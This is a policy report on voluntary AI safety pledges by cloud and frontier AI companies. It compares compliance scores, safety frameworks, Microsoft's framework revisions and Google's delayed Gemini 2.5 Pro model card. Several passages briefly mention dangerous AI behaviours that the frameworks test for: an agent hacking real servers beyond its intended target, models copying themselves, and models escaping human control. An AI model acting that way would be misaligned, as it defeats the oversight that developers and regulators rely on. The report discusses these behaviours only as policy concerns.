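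Courts also help govern AI companies, though they don't necessarily need a pledge to do so. A class action over the Hugging Face attack accuses OpenAI of violating a California statute on unauthorised access to computers. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, relies on such laws to argue that companies already face punishment if they neglect security. Safety advocates reply that these laws apply only after the damage is done, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

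Both are right about some harms. A court can order a company to compensate the owner of a hacked website, which may make the company more careful next time. But if a model helped someone release a pathogen, the damages could exceed what the company could pay, and money wouldn't undo the deaths. In their letter, quoted in ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026), the attorneys general wrote that they were already using state laws to hold developers accountable but that federal oversight was "urgently needed to prevent future disasters".

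### Pledges as first drafts of law

Another defence is that a pledge can serve as a trial run. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), argued that states often have good reasons to prefer soft agreements when they are uncertain about a problem. States can learn how a rule works before they accept it as binding, and an agreement with lower stakes is easier to negotiate. AI companies and governments face similar uncertainty. If developers hire auditors and discover that the auditors need access to training records, legislators can require that access in a later law.

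The accord's text leaves room for this by mentioning possible future laws. Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could supply much of the technical detail. Mark Zuckerberg, who drafted the accord, said that "this isn't the only thing we will ever do" and called it "a start". Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called it "a start" and said that ways of dealing with AI's risks "are still under discussion".

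But the accord's supporters disagree about what should follow it. Basu contrasts Amodei's caution with Sacks's view of the accord as "mission accomplished". The administration's general position is closer to Sacks's. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that on the day of the signing the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump still opposes federal legislation. The accord is of limited use as a first draft of legislation if the people who would have to turn it into law don't intend to.

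Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed the independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency rather than to the company's leaders. His proposal would keep the audits that the companies have already accepted and change who receives the results. A company could object to the new recipient, but it could hardly claim that audits were impossible.

An older example comes from biology, where leading researchers called in 1974 for a voluntary pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year, scientists met at Asilomar in California and recommended precautions for resuming the work. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines and required its grant holders to follow them. Scientists who began with voluntary restraint thus gave the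 government a workable draft of its rules.

Critics could point out that Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA research in the late 1970s but passed none, leaving private companies free to decide whether to follow the guidelines. Defenders could reply that the fears of 1974 proved exaggerated and that a strict statute would have delayed useful research. The researchers also depended on public grants, so the government could easily enforce the guidelines. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, and no public funder has comparable leverage over them.

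Whoever writes the first draft also influences what later drafts treat as the problem. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and 15 of them raised agenda-setting as a way companies influence regulation. The experts were giving opinions, not measuring influence, but their view is plausible because a law modelled on the accord could easily inherit its lack of any threshold for withholding a model.

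### Bargaining over the investment

Governments that host data centres have another argument for pledges. A company that wants land, electricity and ministers' support has a reason to offer something in return, which may include safety promises. Australia's ministers presented Microsoft's investment as this kind of exchange.

Research on mining and oil companies suggests that a host country's bargaining position might even improve with time. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain". Before a company builds a mine, it can demand generous terms by threatening to go elsewhere. Once the company has built the mine, it can't move it, so the government can raise taxes or impose new conditions. On this reasoning, a country that accepted a vague safety memorandum to attract a data centre could insist on model testing a few years later.

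Data centres only partly fit the pattern. The buildings and power connections stay where they are, but the chips inside are a large share of the cost and need replacing every few years, so a company can wind down a site by not replacing them. A company can also move a training run to another country, whereas a copper mine has to stay where the deposit is. Customers who need fast responses, or who have to keep their data in the country, are harder to serve from abroad. The host therefore probably has more power over how companies serve AI to local users than over how they train it, although some of the most serious risks arise in training and in tests before release.

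Critics think the investment weakens governments. Charles Lindblom's *The Market as Prison* (1982) explains how this can happen without lobbying or threats. If a policy makes companies expect lower profits, they invest less, people lose jobs and voters blame the government. Politicians know this, so they avoid such policies. On this account, a minister who has just announced billions in investment can see the disadvantages of a strict safety law without the company pointing them out. The minister has also told voters that the deal is good for them, and would have to explain why it now needed tougher terms.

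Each account can hold for different governments. In the United Arab Emirates, export licences gave the US government clearer leverage over Microsoft than the host country had. Governments competing to host the same data centre are in a much weaker position. They could strengthen it by agreeing on common safety conditions, but each would be tempted to offer the company an exemption.

### A promise that one side controls

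The critics' most basic objection is that the company writes the promise, decides what it means and can stop keeping it. ARI and the other organisations acknowledge that recent voluntary commitments to transparency are "a step forward", but write that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They want government-set standards and mandatory, independent audits. They also argue that neither the public nor legislators can tell whether companies follow "even their own commitments", which means a company might break a promise without embarrassment.

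A company's power to interpret its promise can matter as much as its power to drop it. Under the accord, companies are supposed to ensure that their models do not hack other systems "in unintended ways". If a developer tells an agent to find weaknesses in a test network and the agent breaks into a real company's servers, most people would call that unintended. But the developer might say that it intended the hacking and only the target was wrong. A regulator or court could settle the question, but under the accord the developer interprets the promise first, and the auditor who might dispute that interpretation works for the developer.

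Defenders can reply that statutes also contain vague words, which companies have spent years arguing over. Marchant doesn't claim that soft law is free of these problems. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez catalogued 634 soft-law programmes for AI in 2021 and found that only about three in ten publicly mentioned any way of enforcing or implementing them. Soft-law scholars mostly conclude that programmes need better incentives and outside checks, and few would defend every press statement as governance.

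Competition makes the objection stronger. Pascal complained that "race dynamics" lead developers to make unsafe decisions while the American public bears the consequences. A developer might promise thorough testing and then learn that the tests will delay its next model by three months. If a rival releases a similar model in the meantime, the careful developer loses customers, and the public gains little because the rival's risky model is available anyway. In this situation, even honest leaders could break their promise.

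A joint pledge is supposed to solve this problem, because no developer loses ground if all of them accept the same delay. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said after the signing that the developers were "moving together as one". Shared delay is a serious argument for the accord over six separate press statements, but it depends on each signatory believing that the others will comply, and the accord has no penalty to make that belief reasonable. The accord also doesn't cover developers that didn't sign, including Chinese companies. A national law would have trouble reaching Chinese companies too, but not Microsoft or Amazon.

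The attorneys general want rules that don't depend on this kind of trust. They asked for federal oversight of safety testing, government-led investigations of incidents with public findings, and experienced leaders who can make safety decisions "unburdened by profit maximization". They also want international cooperation to pace AI development. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026) compares AI with aircraft and aspirin, which the government already regulates to protect the public. In both industries, a regulator can keep a new product off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe. The comparison is less helpful in showing how to do this for AI, because engineers understand aircraft failures much better than model misbehavior.

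The signatories would also gain power from part of their letter, which asks Congress to leave state AI laws in place and let state officials enforce federal ones. That is no reason to dismiss their argument, just as Zuckerberg's commercial interests are no reason to dismiss his.

### Whether pledges weaken the demand for law

Critics worry that a weak pledge can do harm by persuading people that the problem is under control. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this idea on environmental policy in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). In their experiments, learning that companies had adopted even fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter government rules.

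The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. This creates a dilemma for anyone designing an AI accord, because wide participation does most to reassure developers that rivals will not undercut them, but it may also do most to reduce demand for a law. The experiments concerned pollution, however, and people may react differently to a technology they find less familiar and more frightening.

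In a Reuters/Ipsos survey published on 22 September, three-quarters of American respondents said that AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage. The poll came a week before the accord, so it can't show whether the signing changed anyone's mind. Pepper Culpepper found in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business tends to get its way on issues few voters follow and has a harder time once they pay attention. A pledge might therefore help companies most by returning AI safety to the kind of technical discussion voters ignore.

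The accord may affect legislators even if public opinion does not change. Zuckerberg had the idea for it after a conversation with Johnson, who as Speaker has great influence over which bills the House votes on. A leader who already doubts that Congress can agree on a law can now say that the companies are dealing with the matter. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap, but it could last a long time if legislators feel less pressure to pass a permanent solution.

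There is a reasonable case that preventing a law in this way can benefit everyone. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models companies that restrain themselves just enough to make a political campaign for regulation not worth its cost. Under some conditions, both the companies and the public are better off, because the public gets some improvement and neither side bears the cost of a political fight. The paper also found that American companies reduced their toxic releases more where membership of conservation groups, its measure of the threat of regulation, was higher.

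This defence depends on the threat being real, because companies in the model restrain themselves to avoid something worse. An administration that praises pledges while promising not to regulate removes part of the reason for keeping them. In the United States, the threat now comes largely from the states, so the attorneys general may be helping the accord work by demanding something stronger. If Congress overrode state AI laws without replacing them, voluntary commitments would probably weaken too.

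Promises about other subjects can also obscure a broken safety pledge. A cloud company could keep its promises on generators, apprenticeships and data security but break the one on model testing, and its overall record would still look excellent.

Advocates of regulation also sometimes combine different subjects. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, Colorado's attorney general asks for "clear, enforceable guardrails" and gives examples of chatbots that encouraged suicide or had sexual conversations with children. These harms are serious, but a law against them could leave the training of frontier models unregulated. It makes sense to ask which risks a proposed statute covers, just as it does with a pledge.

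### Giving cloud companies legal duties

Some researchers think both sides pay too little attention to what cloud companies could do as hosts. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers should have legal obligations to secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against customers who break the rules. On this view, cloud companies' control over compute makes them useful to regulators, but they are unlikely to use that control against their own customers unless the law requires it. This would support the defenders' claim that private companies have abilities governments lack, as well as the critics' claim that voluntary promises don't make good use of them.

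### Four questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to accept for faster progress. But much of it depends on four questions that evidence can help answer.

- *Do companies keep their safety pledges?* If they usually do, the lack of a penalty matters less than critics suppose. If they keep the cheap promises and drop the expensive ones, Pascal's argument about the race becomes much stronger.
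- *Do pledges change what developers do?* A company can keep a promise simply because it had already planned to do what it promised. Defenders need evidence that developers test more, release later or protect their models better than they would have without the pledge.
- *Do cloud companies supervise the developers who rent their computers?* Safety promises by cloud companies would cover much more of the risk if hosts knew what their tenants were training and were willing to intervene. If they don't supervise their tenants, a cloud company's pledge mostly concerns its own models.
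- *What does binding law add?* Critics assume that a law would be more precise, better enforced and harder to abandon than a pledge. Defenders expect it to be slow and soon out of date, and companies may obey a badly written law without becoming any safer.

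## Whether companies keep their safety pledges

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each signed two sets of safety pledges that researchers have since tried to score, one made to the White House in 2023 and the other at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Oracle signed neither. These pledges were not tied to data centre investment, but they are better evidence than the newer documents of whether the companies keep their word. The new White House accord is just over two months old, and the safety paragraphs of the Australian memorandum are too vague to score.

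The three companies have mostly kept the promises that outsiders can easily check, such as publishing a policy by a deadline. There is often too little public evidence to tell whether they have kept the promises that would matter most if a model turned out to be dangerous.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies made eight commitments:

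- to red-team their models, with help from outside experts;
- to share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- to protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model learns in training (anyone who copies them has the model);
- to reward outsiders who report flaws;
- to develop ways of marking AI-made sound and images;
- to publish reports on what their models can do, including the results of safety tests;
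- to research the risks that AI poses to society;
- to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The first version covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Amazon's Titan. A company whose next model did not surpass the frontier could therefore argue that its pledge did not cover that model. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which closed most of this gap.

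The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are narrower and, as written, tougher. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Microsoft's Emirati partner G42 among the 16 original signatories, and others signed later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. The frameworks were due before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Each framework had to define when a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below that level. If the company could not do so, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", in wording that The Independent quoted on the day of the announcement.

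The 2026 accord has no such stopping point, so the companies promised more in Seoul than they did at the White House two years later. But under the Seoul commitments each company sets its own thresholds, and one that sets them high enough will never have to stop. The signatories also promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They set no deadline for publishing anything about a particular model, which later caused trouble for Google.

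### Scores on the White House commitments

The White House did not say what would count as success, so anyone scoring the companies must first decide that. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on an excerpt from the original text. For each indicator, they gave each of the 16 companies a one if it had published enough to show that it had done what the indicator describes, and a zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They counted only what the companies had released by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

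The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. The cloud companies all beat the average. Google had documented 23 of the 30 items (76.7%), Microsoft 22 (73.3%) and Amazon 20 (66.7%).

These totals probably overstate the companies' performance a little, because every indicator counts the same and some were very easy to meet. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Half of the companies made no audio or image models but still received full marks for labelling what such models produce.

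The cloud companies did much worse on some of the items most directly related to dangerous models. None of the three could show that its red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list, which includes biological weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. None could show that it gave the government non-public information about risks; only OpenAI and Anthropic could, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. (Microsoft has since signed testing agreements with the institute's successor and its British counterpart.) Amazon and Microsoft received no point for using outside red-teamers, and Microsoft got none for reporting its safety evaluations.

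The signatories scored lower on protecting model weights than on any other commitment. They had pledged to store the weights securely, limit access to staff who need it, and watch for insiders who might steal them. Microsoft documented two of these three measures, Amazon and Google documented one each, and most of the other companies documented none. The average for this commitment is 17% in one part of the paper and 23% in another, only because Palantir, a data-analysis company, has zero in the first count and full marks in the second.

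Google's single point here probably reflects how little it has published about guarding its models, not how well it guards them. The company rents secure computing to banks and governments, and its own models are among the most valuable things it owns, so it is unlikely to guard them carelessly.

### What public evidence can miss

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no adequate public document, but companies had agreed to publish one only under the commitment on public reporting. Some had a decent reason not to, because a detailed account of how a company protects its weights would also help a thief. However, for each part of the weight-security commitment, at least one company earned the point, so some disclosure must be compatible with good security.

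The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even where a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for instance, received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children there. Scoring a company on its published policy alone would also give it credit for promises it does not keep. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give the example of Elon Musk's xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model and the tests it has been through.

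Two careful readers judged from the documents that Microsoft had publicly shown it kept 73.3% of its promises. The share it actually kept could be higher or lower, and the error may well differ between companies. A firm that has a large communications department and publishes often will look better than a secretive one with the same practices.

Asking the companies directly is a partial check. For *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago* (2024), published in MIT Technology Review, Melissa Heikkilä contacted the seven original signatories, and all but Inflection answered. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on information sharing and reporting, broadly as Wang and colleagues did a year later. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but companies also control what they tell a journalist.

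An auditor with access to the test logs and staff could replace many of these zeros with real answers. Audits under the 2026 accord might eventually do this, but the public would see the answers only if the companies chose to publish them.

### How much the safety frameworks promise

Of the Seoul promises, publishing a safety framework is the easiest to check. Google had one by the time of the summit, and Amazon and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Stelling and colleagues found that six other signatories, including the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu, had published none by then. Signing therefore didn't guarantee that a company would take even this simplest step, though all three cloud companies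 did.

Stelling and her colleagues, who all worked at the research group SaferAI, graded what the companies committed to in the twelve frameworks. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them, and who is in charge. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving a company that writes "we will" a higher score than one that writes "we may consider".

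The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that builds Gemini, scored 20%, and Amazon and Microsoft scored 18% each. G42's framework came third with 24%, but the paper discloses that SaferAI had helped to write it, which is probably a reason to discount that result a little.

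These marks are low, but the standard is very demanding. Nuclear engineers have had decades to work out their procedures, while nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability that a language model will help someone make a pathogen. Comparing the pledges with what other AI companies have already accepted is more informative. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times what Amazon and Microsoft got, so both could have promised far more without inventing new commitments.

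The low marks also affect how to read a company's compliance record. Suppose two developers release equally risky models. One has written down an exact limit, which its model exceeds, while the other has promised to take "appropriate" measures. Only the first has visibly broken its word, although it had the better policy. A count of broken promises would therefore favor companies with vague policies, so a clean record means little until one checks how easily the company could have broken its promises.

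The best-known regular assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), avoids this problem by grading safety practices as a whole. For the index, published in July, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts awarded letter grades in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+. Google DeepMind received a C overall, with its highest grade, a B-, for sharing information and its lowest, a D, for preparing for extreme risks from future systems. The institute noted that it remained unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the company's executives.

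The index does not cover Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle. The institute chose nine companies, mainly by their position on a public ranking of models in April 2026, with some allowance for geography and for companies it had graded before. This makes sense for an index of frontier developers, but it leaves three of the four large cloud providers without a grade, however many safety announcements they make. None of the 37 indicators concerns what a company does as a host.

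The index is also a poor measure of kept promises in the strict sense. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, but a company that declines to endorse it breaks no promise. The institute is an advocacy group as well as an assessor, though it left the grading to the panel. The reviewers did address promises directly when they criticised four leading developers, including Google DeepMind, for weakening earlier pledges to pause. Axios put this finding in the headline of *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

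The table brings together the results for the three cloud companies.

| Measure | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | All companies scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, overall (Wang and colleagues) | 66.7% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 53.3% (average) |
| Red-teaming | 33% | 67% | 33% | 35% (average) |
| Protecting model weights | 33% | 33% | 67% | 17% or 23% (average) |
| Public reporting | 86% | 86% | 71% | 64% (average) |
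| Safety framework, overall (Stelling and colleagues) | 18% | 20% | 18% | 18% (median) |
| Identifying risks | 11% | 22% | 7% | 16% (median) |
| Governance of risks | 21% | 12% | 25% | 20% (median) |
| Safety practices (Future of Life Institute) | Not graded | C | Not graded | C+ to F |

### Microsoft's framework and its revision

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is an example of a specific promise. It tracked three dangerous abilities: helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; carrying out cyberattacks; and doing expert work autonomously, including AI research.

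Microsoft said it would first test its most advanced models on general skills such as reasoning and software engineering. These tests would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and any other model that Microsoft expected to be at the frontier. A model that scored very well would then get a deeper assessment, in which testers would try to draw out its full abilities. They might give it extra tools or train it further on the dangerous task, as a determined attacker would.

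The testers then rate the model low, medium, high or critical for each ability. A model rates high, for example, if it gives someone with a general science education meaningful help in making a known weapon. Microsoft may release a model only if it rates low or medium, but it can add safeguards to a higher-rated model and test it again. If safeguards can't bring the risk down, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment. Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. The company also promised to publish each model's risk classification and the relevant evaluations, leaving out dangerous or commercially sensitive details.

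This is far more precise than anything Microsoft signed in Canberra. An outsider could tell if the company broke parts of it, for instance by releasing a frontier model without publishing a rating. The ratings themselves are harder to challenge, because terms such as "meaningful uplift" leave a lot to the testers' judgement.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a revision published one year later, is stricter in some places and looser in others. Microsoft added two abilities to its list, escaping human control and manipulating people on a large scale. It has not yet set risk levels for either and says it is still researching how to test for them. Until it sets those levels, no test result for either ability would require Microsoft to hold back a model. The company also added a round of general tests after the last stage of training, and it now publishes any material change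 to the framework within 30 days.

The most significant loosening is in repeat testing. In 2025 Microsoft promised to redo the deeper assessment at least every six months. It now does so only after a material change to the risks of a released model, such as significant further training. There is a reasonable case for this, since repeating an expensive test on an unchanged model may reveal little. But users keep finding new ways to get more out of old models, so a model that seemed harmless may prove more capable six months later even if Microsoft hasn't changed it. The general tests still take place every six months and might catch some of these gains.

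Microsoft also began formally reviewing the framework every twelve months instead of every six. It removed its mention of automatically monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which it had given in 2025 as an example of a safeguard it uses where appropriate.

Stelling and colleagues complain that companies often revise their frameworks without recording what changed, which makes it hard to tell a sensible update from a retreat. Microsoft, to its credit, does provide a change log, but it describes the change to repeat testing only as "adjusting the cadence" to match emerging industry standards. A reader has to compare the two versions to learn that the tests became less frequent.

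Microsoft also dropped its own testing threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and now tests whichever models fall under frontier AI laws in the European Union, California and New York. This widens the pledge in one respect, because the European threshold is generally 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth as much. But if legislators narrowed those laws, Microsoft's framework would narrow too.

The framework promises tests of particular models, so model reports are where to check for compliance. In June 2026, Microsoft AI (2026), the division that trains the company's own models, published a technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, which it describes as competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on many benchmarks. The division lists safety among the areas it evaluated and presents it as a balance between refusing harmful requests and answering useful ones.

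Refusal tests matter, but they show only whether a model declines when someone asks for help with a weapon. The framework's deeper assessment measures how much help the model could give someone who had got round the refusal. A model can do very well on refusal tests and still deserve a "high" rating on the deeper assessment. For MAI-Thinking-1, the evidence that Microsoft kept its promise would be the results of the general tests and, if those triggered the deeper assessment, a rating for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy.

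Company-wide totals can't replace such ratings. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. This suggests a large and active review process, but the totals don't show how dangerous a particular model is. The number of models also keeps growing, with Microsoft AI announcing another seven in November.

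### Amazon's framework and its models

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, also from February 2025, is simpler. It sets a separate "critical capability threshold" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it could enable someone without expertise to reliably make and use such a weapon. Amazon promised not to deploy a model that crosses a threshold unless it has suitable safeguards. METR commented on the framework while Amazon was developing it, and Amazon calls it a living document.

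In 2025 Amazon published an evaluation of Nova Premier, then its most capable model, in all three areas. It combined automated tests with red-teaming by experts and with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Amazon concluded that Nova Premier was safe to release. This evaluation is roughly what the company had promised. It was published too late for Wang and colleagues to count, so Amazon's 33% for red-teaming is probably out of date. The weakness is that Amazon chose the thresholds, organised the tests and decided that the model had passed.

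That evaluation can't replace tests of later models. Amazon released Ergo, a model for software engineering and other long tasks, on 1 December 2026 (Amazon, 2026). In Amazon's own tests, Ergo completed 65.4% of unseen programming tasks, compared with 55.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Skill at long programming tasks is closely related to skill at hacking, so the cyberattack threshold is especially relevant to Ergo.

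Ergo is also an open-weights model, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. If a customer misuses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon can close the account. It can't cut off someone running their own copy of Ergo, who can also train away the model's tendency to refuse. Amazon therefore has to carry out its pledge before it releases the model. If testers discover in January that Ergo crosses a threshold, Amazon can stop distributing it but can't get the copies back. Performance scores help customers decide whether to download Ergo, but to check whether Amazon kept its safety pledge, they need the results of testing the model against the three thresholds.

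Amazon and Microsoft have also described their safety practices through the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary scheme of the G7 group of large economies. Amazon's submission refers readers to an appendix of its safety framework for its security practices, and adds that the company uses outside expertise "where appropriate", including to update its thresholds. Microsoft's submission likewise explains how the company handles severe risks by describing its own framework. Gathering the policies in one place is convenient, but citing one pledge in support of another adds no evidence that the company keeps either.

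### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The clearest public dispute over one of these pledges was about how soon a company must publish a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and opened the model to free users within days.

In TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, said that an experimental release was a limited way to gather feedback before the full launch. She said Google had already safety-tested and red-teamed the model, and would publish the model card once the model was generally available. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, before general availability. Outside experts criticised it for including too little about the tests, and Google published a more detailed version on 28 April.

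In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul (*60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, 2025). It said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks, some of them by outside testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

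Both sides have a point, partly because they were arguing about different things. Google's critics had no proof that it had skipped any tests, and Google's assurance that it had run them did not answer the complaint that it had published the results late. The Seoul text supports Google on timing, because the signatories promised openness but set no deadline. Publishing a report after five weeks therefore arguably still kept the pledge.

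Google's conduct is harder to defend under the 2023 White House commitments, in which companies promised reports for "all new significant model public releases" within scope. Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's most capable model at the time, and ordinary people were using it, so the release was public even though Google called it experimental. On a plain reading, Google kept this promise, but late.

A five-week delay matters because a safety report is most useful before many people depend on the model, while there is still time for an outside expert to spot a missing test. The label also let Google decide when its duty to report began. A company could keep a model in "experimental" or "preview" status for months, with millions of people using it, and still say the report was not yet due. The letter's signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to commit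 to a timetable for its reports. This would take a company little extra work if it has finished its safety tests before the release, as Google said it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

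## Whether pledges change what developers do

Google said it had safety-tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before the public could use it. If it would have run the same tests without signing any pledge, it kept its word but the pledge changed nothing. A broken pledge can still have an effect. For example, a developer that would normally run five tests might promise 20 and run 15, which is 10 more than it would have run otherwise. Compliance scores therefore can't show whether pledges work, because that depends on how the developer would have behaved without the pledge, which nobody can observe directly.

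### An invented example with twenty developers

The usual substitute is to compare companies that signed with companies that didn't. Suppose ten developers sign a pledge to publish a safety framework and ten others refuse. On the day of signing, six signers and one non-signer already have a framework. Two years later, eight signers and three non-signers have one.

| | Before the pledge | Two years later | Change |
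|---|---|---|---|
| Ten signers | 6 (60%) | 8 (80%) | +20 points |
| Ten non-signers | 1 (10%) | 3 (30%) | +20 points |
| Gap between them | 50 points | 50 points | 0 |

The signers' figure rose by 20 percentage points over time, but so did the non-signers', perhaps because customers had started asking every developer for a framework. Subtracting the non-signers' rise from the signers' leaves an effect of zero. The 50-point gap between the groups in the final figures therefore can't be credited to the pledge. It is a selection effect that existed before anyone signed, because the developers who already had frameworks were the most willing to promise one.

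Economists call this subtraction "difference-in-differences". It assumes that without the pledge, the signers would have changed as much as the non-signers did, which may be wrong even here. Two of the four signers that lacked a framework at the start published one, compared with two of the nine non-signers that lacked one. On that count the signers moved faster, but with so few companies the difference could easily be chance. The non-signers may also have copied the signers, in which case the pledge raised both groups and the subtraction hides its effect.

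### Safety frameworks before and after Seoul

The Seoul commitments come closest to a real test of whether pledges change what developers do, because they set a deadline for publishing a safety framework. Three of the 16 companies that signed in May 2024 already had one. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind four days before the signing. By the deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025, ten of the 16 had one, counting one that xAI labelled a draft.

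The timing suggests that the pledge had an effect. Of the seven companies that published frameworks between the Seoul and Paris summits, six, including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, did so within about a week of each other in early February 2025. That would be unlikely if each had decided independently that it needed a framework. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2025, including some that had joined the commitments after Seoul, and still twelve in December. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers that had not signed, had published nothing comparable by the deadline.

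The Seoul commitments seem to have led several companies, including two of the largest cloud providers, to write and publish a framework sooner than they would have otherwise. They had less effect on the developers that led the field in 2024, which already had frameworks.

Counting which developers had a framework before the pledge could understate its effect, though, because Google may have published its framework in anticipation of the signing. Amazon and Microsoft had also described their safety policies before Seoul, when the British government asked leading developers to do so ahead of its own summit in November 2023.

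Whether a pledge changes what a company tests and releases matters more than whether the company publishes a framework. Amazon's evaluation of Nova Premier covered the same three areas as its framework, which suggests that the framework shaped how Amazon organised the tests. A model delayed or withheld because of a framework would be much stronger evidence, but neither Amazon nor Microsoft appears to have announced one. Frameworks published since the start of 2026 are also weaker evidence that the pledge had an effect, because some laws now require them.

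### Outside evaluators and the September accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 offers a second test, since its signatories promised to work with an external auditor or evaluator. On 15 October Anthropic, one of the signatories, announced that METR staff were working inside the company. On 16 November OpenAI, another signatory, named four organisations that would do similar work there. Someone who looked only at events after the signing would probably count this as a success for the accord.

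Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised access to outside evaluators before the accord. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic "unilaterally" to giving evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the commitment on 12 September, 17 days before the accord, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day.

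The companies' own accounts mostly support this order of events. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites the earlier commitment first, then the accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the accord as having "advocated similar steps across the industry". METR had reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports even earlier, in 2025, using internal documents and interviews with key employees. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures in some form, or had promised to.

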